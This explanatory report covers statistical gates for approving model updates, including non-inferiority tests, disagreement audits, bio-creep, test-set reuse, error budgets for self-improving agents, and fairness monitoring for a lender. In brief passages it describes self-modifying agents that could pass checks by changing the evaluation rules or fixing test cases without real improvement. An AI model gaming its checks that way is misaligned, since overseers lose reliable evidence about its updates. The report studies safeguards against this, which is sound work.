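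Let D be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's, and let D̂ be an estimate of D from a test, with standard error σ. The *non-inferiority margin* ε is the largest loss that the lender will accept from an update. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares several ways a gate can apply the margin, using an example in which the candidate is 20 points worse than the incumbent, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10.

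| Rule | Release the candidate if | Chance of releasing this harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 6.7% |
| No significant harm | D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 0.08% |

Under the no-significant-harm rule, the lender releases a candidate unless the data prove it harmful, whereas the non-inferiority rule requires the data to prove that any loss is within the margin. The difference grows when data are scarce. With a quarter as many test cases, the standard error doubles to 20 points, and the lender would release the same bad candidate 81% of the time under the no-significant-harm rule, compared with 0.8% under the non-inferiority rule. A team could therefore make a bad update more likely to pass the no-significant-harm rule by testing it less.

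Some gates accept a candidate only when there is strong evidence that it is better than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes one for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts. It uses only the test cases that exactly one of the two versions gets right, because the others don't show which version is better. The gate starts with a notional capital of 1 and bets half of its current capital on the candidate in each case. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. A candidate that is no better wins at most half of these cases on average, so the capital is not expected to grow. The gate accepts the candidate at the 5% level once the capital passes 20, and eight straight wins are enough to reach that point.

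In ZayxShawn's experiments, each run contained one planted improvement among many useless changes. Under the common rule of keeping any change that raises the test score, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no gain on fresh problems. The betting gate accepted only the planted improvement. This evidence is weak because it comes from a preprint with five runs for each of two small models. The lender also does not always need proof of improvement. For example, when a supplier withdraws an input field, the model that uses the replacement field only has to be about as good as the old one.

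### Certifying every slice

Zhang and colleagues turn the non-inferiority rule into a release procedure. The lender fixes the slices, scores and margins in advance. It develops candidates on one set of data and freezes the one it wants to release. It then scores that candidate and the incumbent on the same cases from a separate set, and releases the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test in every slice. If the candidate fails in any slice, the lender keeps the incumbent and ends the attempt. Testing a repaired candidate requires new cases or a sequential test planned in advance, because the lender has already learned from the old cases.

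The lender can test each slice at the full 5% level, without a Bonferroni correction, however many slices there are. This is because a candidate that does too much harm in some slice gets through only if that slice's own test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this procedure an *intersection-union test*. Extra slices do make good candidates more likely to be rejected. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing in each of 32 independent slices, its chance of passing in all of them is only 19%.

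Testing several candidates requires a correction because each harmful one could pass by chance. The lender can divide the 5% by the number of candidates, or it can fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. In a simulation with 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, at least one passed an uncorrected test in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

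In another simulation, with 512 test cases per slice, the candidate lost 2.2 points on one of 32 slices, exceeding the 2-point margin. The no-significant-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. With a single slice, the no-significant-harm rule had released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. It did worse with 32 slices because the usual correction for multiple tests makes harm harder to detect, and the rule releases a candidate when it detects no significant harm.

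The procedure has not yet approved a real update. In tests on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, it rejected the candidate and kept the current model in all five runs. The result was the same after further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, too few to rule out a loss of 3 points. The work is a recent preprint that has not been independently replicated, and most of its evidence comes from simulated scores.

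Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases per slice that is enough to pass a good candidate with probability 1 − β:

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

K is the number of slices, and α is the permitted error. W is the width of the range of possible score differences on one case, which is 2 if each model scores between 0 and 1. γ is the distance between the candidate's true difference and the margin. Suppose the lender's candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the margin is 2 points, and there are two slices, the smaller group and everyone else. Under the formula, the candidate needs about 53,000 cases in each slice for an 80% chance of passing. The smaller group submits 200 applications a week, so collecting that many cases would take about five years even if every outcome were known.

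The formula requires so many cases because it allows for two models that could differ on every case. Successive versions of a model usually agree on most cases. If they disagree on 2% of the smaller group's applications, a normal approximation suggests that about 430 cases would be enough, or just over two weeks' worth. The approximation lacks the formula's guarantee at small sample sizes, but it shows how many fewer cases a gate can need when it takes agreement into account.

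### Why agreement limits the damage

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases a whole gate, called DISCERN, on this saving. Suppose two models make different decisions on a share ρ of cases. Wherever they make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases add nothing to the difference between them. Each disagreement changes the number of correct decisions by at most one. Over n cases there are ρn disagreements, so the totals differ by at most ρn. Dividing by n gives

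|accuracy of candidate − accuracy of incumbent| ≤ ρ

If the lender's two models disagree on 40 of 2,000 applications, or 2%, their accuracy on the 2,000 differs by at most 2 percentage points. The difference is that large only if one model is right on all 40.

The bound applies to accuracy measured as the share of correct decisions. It does not cover the lender's own accuracy limit, which applies to how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, because a candidate could reorder all the applicants above the cut-off without changing any decision.

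A 2-point bound on accuracy also doesn't guarantee a small bound on financial loss. When errors have unequal costs, Balachandran multiplies ρ by the largest possible difference in loss on one case. For the lender this is €2,000, the cost of approving rather than refusing someone who defaults. Forty disagreements could therefore cost up to €80,000 a week, more than the usual weekly profit of €70,000. In this worst case, the candidate approves 40 extra people and all of them default, which the bound alone cannot rule out.

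The disagreements may also fall mostly on one group. If all 40 are in the smaller group, they affect 20% of its 200 applications, and its accuracy could fall by 20 points while the overall bound stays at 2 points. The lender therefore needs a separate disagreement rate for each group of applications it cares about.

### DISCERN's two tiers

DISCERN's label-free tier uses no outcomes. The lender runs the candidate in shadow mode, counts the decisions that differ from the incumbent's, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate. If this limit is below the margin, the candidate passes. The count covers every applicant, including those the incumbent refuses.

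Suppose a candidate model changes 24 of one week's 2,000 decisions, or 1.2%. The 95% upper limit is about 1.7%, so the candidate meets a 2-point margin overall. But 14 of those changes are among the smaller group's 200 applications, which is 7% with an upper limit of about 11%, so the candidate fails for that group. This doesn't prove harm, and a credit officer can read the 14 files the same day. The example uses one fixed batch, whereas DISCERN uses a confidence sequence.

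The labelled tier takes over when the models disagree too often. It collects true outcomes for only a random sample of the cases on which they disagree. If each disagreement has a 50% chance of being selected, each selected one counts double, which keeps the estimate right on average. The candidate passes once the upper limit on its extra errors falls below the margin. DISCERN raises an alarm once the lower limit rises above zero.

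The chance of selection can vary between cases, as long as it never falls below a fixed minimum. It may depend on the application, earlier results or another model's prediction of which cases are suspicious. A poor prediction wastes labels but cannot invalidate the verdict. Selection must not depend on the case's own outcome, because if staff look up cases where the borrower has already complained or missed a payment, bad outcomes are over-represented and the guarantee no longer holds.

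Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models. In 715 of them, the update changed a simple classifier that worked on features extracted from text, documents or images. The other 70 were pairs of fine-tuned language models. Complete labels were available for checking the verdicts, and the experiments replayed most pairs several times. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of benign updates used no labels. The 163 benign audits with too much disagreement for the label-free tier used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling with the same statistical method. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 audits of updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points, and it raised none for benign updates.

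The 56% depends heavily on which updates were tested. The benign ones included retraining with a new random seed and storing the weights at lower precision. Most types of benign update typically changed well under 1% of decisions. Some of the fine-tuned language models gave different decisions from their predecessors in up to 31% of cases. A lender that refits its model during a recession may also see far more decisions change than these benign updates produced. The study is a preprint by a single researcher and has not been independently replicated, and its code is due to be released only on publication.

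The labelled tier also needs the outcome of every disagreement it selects, and the lender has no outcomes for applicants whom the incumbent rejected. Suppose the models disagree on 40 applicants a week, and each model would approve 20 of them. The lender could approve a random half of the 20 whom only the candidate would approve, and count each outcome twice. If 15% of them defaulted, these ten loans would lose about €45 each on average, or €450 a week. That is much less than the €5,500 a week for the random sample described earlier, because the lender spends money only on cases that help to compare the models.

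The outcomes still arrive too late for the lender to use them when deciding whether that week's candidate should go into service, so for weekly releases it has to rely on the label-free tier and on staff who read the disputed files. The lender can use the later outcomes to check whether the gate has been approving the right candidates.

### Declaring where an update may act

A limit on disagreement suits updates that should change very little, but it would block many useful updates. Suppose the lender retrains its model to improve decisions about applicants under 25, who make up 10% of all applicants, and the candidate changes 30% of those decisions. Overall disagreement is then at least 3%, so the candidate fails a 2% limit even if it treats everyone else as before.

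Usama and Qadir propose *declared change envelopes* for such cases. Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a hash of that specification. After training, the old and new models run side by side on unlabelled traffic. *Leakage* is the share of out-of-scope decisions that changed, and *containment* is the share of changed decisions that are in scope. Suppose the lender declares under-25s as the scope, and the candidate changes 60 of the 200 decisions on them and 90 of the other 1,800. Leakage is then 90/1,800 = 5% and containment is 60/150 = 40%.

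The developer has to commit to the scope before training, because otherwise they could define it to include whatever had changed. The scope also has to be small, since one that covered every applicant would have zero leakage no matter what the update changed. Such a certificate could support the EU and FDA rules described earlier on changes declared in advance, but it shows only where decisions changed. The lender still needs outcomes to find out whether decisions on under-25s improved.

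The faster of the two tests needs 172 cases to certify that leakage is below a preset limit of 2% at the 5% error level, if no decision has changed. If true leakage is 1%, it typically needs about 1,070 cases, which the lender receives in less than a week.

### How far real updates spread

The team trained language models on narrow tasks and tested them on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. The updates used *LoRA*, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. For updates on medical questions, legal questions and one new filing policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope.

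One medical update to a model with 7 billion parameters changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Rerunning the unchanged model with the questions grouped differently altered only 0.7% of answers, through tiny numerical differences, so such differences explain little of the change in non-medical answers. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but this average hid the 7.7% of non-medical answers that had switched between right and wrong.

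The policy update shows how training on a narrow change can leak into unrelated questions. The update was meant to file science and technology news under business, which meant choosing option C instead of option D. The model made this change, but it also partly learned to prefer the letter C. On unrelated questions, more than 80% of the answers that changed moved to C, and accuracy fell by about 10 points. When the team shuffled the order of the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

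### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage with a penalty during training, which they call *anchoring*. The new model sees unlabelled questions as well as its training examples, and the penalty grows as its answer probabilities move away from the incumbent's:

training loss = task loss + β × average divergence from the incumbent's answers

The *divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, leakage fell from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 7.9% to 1.8% for the policy update with shuffled options. Across two models and three kinds of update, anchored LoRA candidates passed a 5% leakage limit after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled cases outside the scope, while no candidate trained with ordinary LoRA passed.

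Simpler remedies worked less well. Scaling the policy update down to a quarter of its size lowered leakage but lost about half of the intended change. Penalising differences on the training questions themselves either left too much leakage or suppressed the update. The anchor questions have to resemble live traffic in format, but their topics matter less.

Anchoring can reduce the gains from training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training raised accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points, while anchored training raised it by only 1.5 to 2.2. On Mistral-7B, anchoring reduced leakage but in most tests did not bring it down to the 5% limit. The researchers published their code and repeated the main tests on questions they had set aside, but this study too is a recent preprint, and no independent group has replicated it.

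Average leakage can also hide damage in particular slices. An anchored update meant to change a set of facts had only 5.3% leakage overall, but it changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related facts. As with disagreement rates, the developer has to measure leakage separately in every slice that matters.

For the lender, anchoring would also preserve the current model's mistakes. After a large employer closes, for example, anchoring penalises a candidate for correcting outdated risk estimates outside its declared scope, and the audit counts those corrections as leakage. If the lender knew about the closure, it could declare the affected region as the scope. But during a general recession, the right response may be to change decisions about everyone, in which case no narrow scope makes sense.

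### Open-ended answers

Loan decisions and multiple-choice answers from two model versions can be compared directly. For free text, Usama and Qadir asked another language model whether the new version's response had substantially the same content as the old one's. They did not check that model's judgments against human ones. On 2,000 chat prompts, grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model stayed the same, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long response can alter everything after it. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of responses, and anchored updates changed 23% to 40%.

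No update passed a limit of 5% or even 10%, and neither did the unchanged model. Software that gives identical results regardless of how it groups requests would remove some of this noise. The team also suggests reducing each response to its decision, such as granting or refusing a request, and comparing only those decisions.

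## Controlling mistakes over a long series of updates

A lender that updates every week uses its gate 52 times a year, and the chance of at least one error grows with each use, as it does for false alarms in weekly monitoring. If all 52 candidates are harmful and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 93%. If only ten are harmful, the chance is 40%.

Permitted losses also add up, even if every test result is correct. If each candidate may lose 0.5 percentage points of accuracy against the incumbent, the lender can lose 26 points in a year without breaking its rule. A real series would include some gains, but a developer who keeps trading a little accuracy for a cheaper or simpler model could come close to that loss.

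A second comparison, with the frozen reference model, limits the total decline. If the lender also rejects any candidate more than 2 points worse than the first release, the decline stops after four updates. However, this comparison does not protect improvements that the lender makes after the first release.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers met this problem first. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, the approved drugs can slowly get worse, which statisticians call *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect in software that updates under a plan agreed with the FDA. They argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because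 companies can change software quickly and easily.

The researchers measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick people whom a model identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom it clears. A candidate model was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved at least one. Even this rule allows both measures to decline over successive updates. If one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 of sensitivity, each measure ends up 1.25 points lower.

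The team simulated a developer who proposes such candidates for 200 rounds. In a second simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse for ten rounds and better for ten. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final approved version over 50 runs.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
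| Accept everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with a limit on the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same tests, with a limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Testing only against the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Testing only against the original worked there but did badly in the second simulation, because the original was weak and nearly every later version beat it. That policy approved about 43 versions in 100 rounds. The last two policies, which test against all approved versions, approved about three each and were the only ones that did well in both simulations.

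These two policies test a candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and reject it at the first test it fails. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full error level allotted to that candidate. The allotments come from a budget, which in the simulations allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. A candidate's share returns to the budget once its tests are more than 15 rounds old. Otherwise, the budget would shrink until hardly any candidate could pass, a problem known as *alpha-death*.

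The last policy in the table also adds to the budget whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark version. It rewards proven improvements rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly equal models.

These safeguards slow down good updates too. When every candidate improved both measures by 4 points, all the updating policies ended at about 80% sensitivity, but the two cautious ones took longer to get there. Their sensitivity averaged about 75.5% over the whole run, compared with 79% for the policy that accepted every update.

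The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays constant. In a simulation where two versions alternated as the better one, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), a follow-up for changing populations, adds the option to abstain for a fixed penalty. For the lender, abstaining would mean passing an application to a credit officer. The method runs a range of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those with the lowest losses so far. A model version can make predictions only if an upper bound on its expected loss is below the abstention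 penalty plus a margin. The expected average loss then stays below the penalty plus a small margin, however bad the candidate versions are. But this holds only if conditions change no faster than an assumed rate and true outcomes arrive for a representative sample in every round. The lender's outcomes arrive six months late and leave out refused applicants.

### A reference that can only improve

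Testing against every approved version takes more work as the list grows. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) propose a safeguard that takes less work, for robots that learn one task after another. In their example, the success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A test that allows a 5-point drop from the original version would approve the last update.

Their gate keeps one reference version for each old task. An accepted candidate becomes the new reference for a task only if the test shows that it is at least as good as the old one, so the reference never gets worse, apart from statistical errors. An improvement too small to prove does not change the reference, so later updates can undo that improvement.

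The lender could use the same rule for its accuracy limit. It should still keep the first release running, because a changing reference is less useful for telling whether the world or the model has changed.

### How a reused test set wears out

The tests so far assume that nobody used the test cases to design or choose the candidate. Suppose the lender tests all 52 candidates on the same 1,000 loans, and each candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent but makes different decisions on 2% of cases. The measured difference then has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and if the differences are independent, the best of the 52 will on average look 1 point better than the incumbent. If the lender adopts that candidate and develops new ones from it, later rounds can add further gains that exist only on those 1,000 loans.

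More information leaks from the test set if the learning system sees more than scores. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that a system may build its next candidate from a few failed test cases or a summary of common errors. It can then fix those cases without getting better at the task. Balachandran also warns that repeated use exhausts a fixed test suite.

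The most direct remedy is to test each candidate only on data collected after the developer has proposed it, as Feng and colleagues do. With test-then-train evaluation, the lender gets about 1,000 fresh cases a week. If these are too few to judge the candidate, the lender has to wait for more.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier and twice chose the most promising of three further-trained versions. The second choice beat its predecessor by 0.43 points on the images used for choosing, but not on fresh ones. In 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images, with repeats allowed, there were 401 that only the new version classified correctly and 405 that only the old one did, so the gate rejected the update. The result is valid for accuracy on that pool, but a system that gradually adapted to the pool could pass such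 tests without improving on other images.

If fresh data are scarce, the lender can limit what the developer learns from each test by revealing only "pass" or "fail". Until the first pass, every verdict is "fail", so the developer could have listed all the candidates in advance, and dividing the 5% error level by the number of candidates is enough. After a pass, the lender should replace the test set. If it keeps the set, it has to allow for every possible sequence of verdicts. Ten rounds of pass-or-fail verdicts can lead to 1,023 different candidates, so each test would have to use an error level of about 0.005%.

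Even with limited feedback, an old test set cannot be used to evaluate every update. Feng and colleagues point out that methods designed for competitions with repeated entries cannot assess a model that uses a new input, because the old cases don't contain that input.

A third remedy is to demand more of results on reused cases. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, normally requires evidence that a candidate's true loss is smaller than a margin ε. If ζ is the probability that the next test case has been used before, TRUST reduces the permitted loss to

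ε − 2βζ

The user chooses β, the strength of the correction. In the main experiments, ε was 10 points and β was 0.01, so the permitted loss was 10 points on new cases and 8 points once every case had been used.

The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates the scores by no more than this allowance, and the team offers no way to measure the inflation. In a test with one language model on one set of questions, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement when β was zero, compared with 0% when β was 0.03. The total gain was highest when β was 0.01.

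### A budget for any bad acceptance

Fresh test cases keep each test valid, but the chance of at least one mistake still grows with the number of tests. Wu and colleagues limit the probability of *ever* accepting an update that brings no improvement. The name of their framework refers to the Gödel machine, a proposed program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test and give each test part of a lifetime error budget δ. One of their schedules gives test number k the level

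α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the 52nd 0.0018%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the levels, so it also stays below 5%. Balachandran shows that the audits in DISCERN can also share a single budget across a series of updates.

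A gate based on betting accepts a candidate when the capital reaches 1/α, which rises from 40 at the first test to 2,200 at the tenth and about 55,000 at the 52nd. If each win multiplies the capital by 1.5, as in the gate from *PACE* described earlier, the candidate needs ten straight wins at the first test, 19 at the tenth and 27 at the 52nd. A lender that plans exactly 52 tests can instead split the budget equally, so that every test requires 18 straight wins.

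Failed and interrupted tests count towards k, and restarting the software must not reset the count. Wu and colleagues also put the evaluator, access to the test data and the budget records out of the candidate's reach, because an update could otherwise pass by changing the rules.

The strict levels make small improvements hard to accept. In one calculation, with at most 512 test cases, a candidate with a modest real advantage had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the level for the tenth test. No test at that stricter level could raise the chance above 15% with so few cases. If the strength of evidence from one test also has a fixed limit, a gate with this kind of budget will almost certainly stop accepting updates eventually.

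The experiments give only weak support for a lifetime budget. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a gate that relied on a quick eight-case check accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Statistical Gödel Machines accepted no such updates in any run, but a gate that simply tested each update at the 5% level did equally well with fewer test cases.

In four other simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a bad acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of updates that made no difference, and it lowered final performance in all four simulations. The protection may be more useful where harmful candidates are common.

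### A budget for the share of bad acceptances

TRUST limits the *false evolution rate*, Gao and colleagues' term for the expected share of accepted updates whose loss is at least ε. Under this standard, one bad update among 20 is less serious than one among two, so a system with a good record can use looser tests.

Let q be the largest acceptable share, B_t the budget left before round t, and R the number of updates accepted so far. The system starts with B₁ = q. In each round, it sets aside a fraction ρ_t of the remaining budget and calculates the level of the test:

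α_t = ρ_t × B_t × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum

It then deducts α_t/(R + 1) from the budget, whether or not the candidate passes. By default, the fraction spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining rounds. With q = 30% and 30 rounds, as in the experiments, each round uses 1 percentage point of the budget. The test level is 1% until the first acceptance and, if the maximum allows it, 5% after four, so the betting capital needed for acceptance falls from 100 to 20.

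The factor R + 1 is safe because a bad update accepted after R others can make up at most 1/(R + 1) of all accepted updates. The chance of accepting it is at most α_t, so it adds at most α_t/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad updates. The procedure deducts this amount, and the deductions never total more than q.

A language model can adjust the fraction of the budget used in each round, giving more to candidates that look promising. It must decide before the test, so a poor judgement can waste some of the budget without breaking the guarantee. There is little evidence that this helps. In one setting, the final score was 44.9% with the language model's advice and 43.8% without it, a gap smaller than the standard error of either score.

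The main experiments tested two language models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, making six settings. Each setting had five runs, in which agents rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds. The table shows averages across the settings. In it, an accepted update counts as bad if it brought no improvement on separate test questions, which is a stricter standard than the 10-point margin in the guarantee.

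| Gate | Share of accepted updates that were bad | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher validation score | 45.59% | 23.64 |
| *PACE*, which limits errors in each round | 1.11% | 22.40 |
| Statistical Gödel Machines, better of two versions | 0% | 2.77 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.84 |

TRUST greatly reduced the number of bad updates accepted, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher than that of the simplest gate, which did better in two of the six settings. The simplest gate accepted enough good updates to offset its mistakes. Its main drawback was instability, as its largest drop in performance during a run averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 points for TRUST.

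Statistical Gödel Machines accepted three updates across all runs of its better version and none in the other. The validation sets had only 200 cases. At that size, with a 5% lifetime budget and the schedule above, a test that assumes scores vary as widely as possible requires a measured gain of more than 19 points in the first round and 28 points in the tenth.

TRUST's guarantee also does not rule out bio-creep, because TRUST compares each candidate with the latest version and does not count a loss smaller than the margin as a bad acceptance. With a 10-point margin, three updates that each lose 9 points would all be acceptable. The lender would therefore need a much smaller margin and a second test against a fixed reference.

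The choice of budget depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a single bad update could put the lender in breach of discrimination law, a budget for any bad acceptance is appropriate. If a bad update would only cause a small loss of accuracy that the lender can reverse within weeks, limiting the share of acceptances that are bad lets through more of the useful updates.

### How many good updates a cautious gate rejects

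A gate that rejects everything makes no bad acceptances, so error rate alone is a poor measure of a gate's value. Ma and Wu also count *missed opportunities*, rounds in which at least one good candidate was available and the gate adopted none. They count rounds rather than candidates because the gate can adopt only one candidate per round. If four candidates are good and the gate adopts one, the other three don't count as missed opportunities.

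In a simulation, a robot learned to push objects over 32 runs of eight updates each. Each update had to improve the new task by at least 5 points and lose no more than 5 points on any old task. In 233 of the 256 rounds, there was a candidate that met both conditions. The evaluation budget was the number of simulated attempts available for testing each update.

| Evaluation budget | Updates admitted by a paired test | Missed opportunities |
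|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 233 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 152 |
| 20,000 | 229 | 4 |

No admitted update broke the conditions. A more conservative test, which allows for the possibility that two versions differ on every case, admitted no updates at any of these budgets. In an example with three comparisons, the conservative test needed 4,229 pairs of attempts per comparison to confirm that an old skill had not changed. The paired test needed 117, because it takes into account how rarely the versions differ. At the eighth update, with ten comparisons, the numbers were 8,519 and 222.

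In a further simulation, each decision affected what the robot learned next. With a budget of 2,000, the paired gate missed 60% of its opportunities, and the robot ended with a 60% success rate across all tasks. The rate was 31% without updates. It was 28% when the robot trained only on each new task without a gate, because it forgot its old tasks. A robot that mixed old examples into its training and accepted every update reached 100%, so in this simulation the training method improved success more than the gate did.

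The robot's world was very simple, and one candidate in each round was designed to leave old skills untouched, which favours the paired test. Ma and Wu did not test a physical robot, and a real system could need a very different number of attempts.

The lender can estimate how often it rejects better model updates if it archives the rejected candidates. Once loans from the following months have matured, it can use them to score both the archived candidates and the versions it kept. This comparison has the same bias from refused applicants, so it should include the random sample of applicants whom the model would have turned down. If many rejected candidates turn out to have been better, the lender can collect more test cases or widen its margins for future updates.

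## Monitoring fairness between groups as the model changes

A model can pass every accuracy test over many updates and still change how the lender treats one group compared with another. The slice-wise gate described earlier compares the candidate model with the incumbent on each group separately. A fairness monitor instead compares the groups with each other, so the lender must first decide what should be equal between them.

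### Three meanings of equal treatment

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | smaller group) = P(approved | everyone else)

*Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, smaller group) = P(approved | would repay, everyone else)

*Calibration within groups* requires a risk score to mean the same thing in every group. If the model gives some people a default risk of s, a share s of them should default, whichever group they belong to:

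P(default | score = s, group = g) = s, for every s and g

The lender can check demographic parity on the day it makes its decisions, because the check needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. Calibration and equal opportunity also require loan outcomes. Ordinary approved loans show whether low scores are calibrated, but checking high scores requires the small random sample of applicants who receive loans despite their scores. Equal opportunity depends on the same sample, because it counts applicants who would have repaid but were refused.

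An update can improve one of these metrics and worsen another. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two risk levels, with default rates of 10% and 25%, and the lender approves everyone with a score of 10%. Of the 200 applicants in the smaller group, 80 (40%) are at the lower risk level, compared with 900 (50%) of the 1,800 other applicants. The table compares three versions of the model that differ only in how they treat the smaller group.

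| Version | Approval gap | Gap among people who would repay | Actual default rate of the smaller group's borrowers scored at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scores everyone correctly | 10 points | 10.1 points | 10% |
| B: also gives a score of 10% to 20 higher-risk members of the smaller group | 0 | 0.8 points | 13% |
| C: gives a score of 10% to 100 members of the smaller group at random | 0 | 4.5 points | 19% |

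Moving from A to B closes the approval gap but makes the scores too optimistic for the smaller group. If the lender then refits the model on the resulting defaults, the new version may return to A and reopen the gap. Moving from B to C makes the model worse at finding good borrowers in the smaller group, but a monitor that tracks only approval rates would show no change.

Better modelling cannot always remove such conflicts. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that when groups have different outcome rates and share one cut-off, gaps on some metrics are expected by definition.

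### How many weeks to combine

Even the approval gap is hard to measure in a small group. With approval rates near 50%, the standard error of one week's gap is

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/1,800) = 3.7 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 7.3 points. If the lender measures a gap of 5 points in one week, the true gap could plausibly be from −2.3 to 12.3 points. The smaller group causes nearly all of this uncertainty. Even with an unlimited number of applicants in the larger group, the margin would be 6.9 points.

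Pooling several weeks of data reduces the margin but delays the response to a sudden change. In the last column of the table, an update suddenly widens the gap from zero to 10 points.

| Weeks pooled | 95% margin | Chance of distinguishing a steady 5-point gap from zero | Weeks until the pooled gap reaches 5 points after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 points | 27% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 77% | 2 |
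| 8 | 2.6 points | 97% | 4 |
| 13 | 2.0 points | over 99% | 7 |
| 52 | 1.0 point | over 99% | 26 |

A 13-week average also mixes the decisions of 13 model versions. If some versions favoured one group and some the other, their gaps can cancel out. The lender's change plan avoids this mixing and most of the delay by having each candidate version rescore the last four weeks of applications. Rescoring 26 weeks instead would reduce the margin to 1.4 points. Rescoring past applications wouldn't show the effect of a later change in who applies, so the lender still has to monitor live decisions.

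Measuring equal opportunity requires outcomes for refused applicants as well as rescoring. About two of the 20 refused applicants who receive loans at random each week belong to the smaller group. After a year, the lender has made about 104 of these loans to members of that group and can estimate the share of its refused applicants who would have repaid, with a margin of about 8 percentage points. The resulting margin on the group's approval rate among good borrowers is about 3 points.

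### Betting on a gap

A lender that checks the gap in approval rates between two groups every week runs into the problem of repeated looks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves it with the kind of betting game described in the first section, with the bettor now betting that the two rates differ.

Before each bet, the bettor chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake is a bet that the lender favours the other applicants. The bettor then sees new decisions from both groups. Let a be the approval rate among the other applicants in this bet, and let b be 1 if the lender approved the member of the smaller group and 0 if it did not. The capital changes to

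new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (a − b))

If applications arrive evenly, each bet compares one applicant from the smaller group with the average of nine other applicants. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the lender approved five of the nine. The capital grows by 11% if the lender refused the applicant from the smaller group and shrinks by 9% if it approved them. When both groups have the same true approval rate, a − b averages zero, so the capital stays the same on average. The test reports a gap when the capital reaches 20, which again limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

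An algorithm sets each stake from earlier results, starting at zero and moving towards the side that would have won so far. If the true gap is 5 points, a bettor who knew the best stake from the start would typically need about 670 bets, or a little over three weeks of applications. Learning the stake takes longer, and halving the gap makes the wait more than four times as long.

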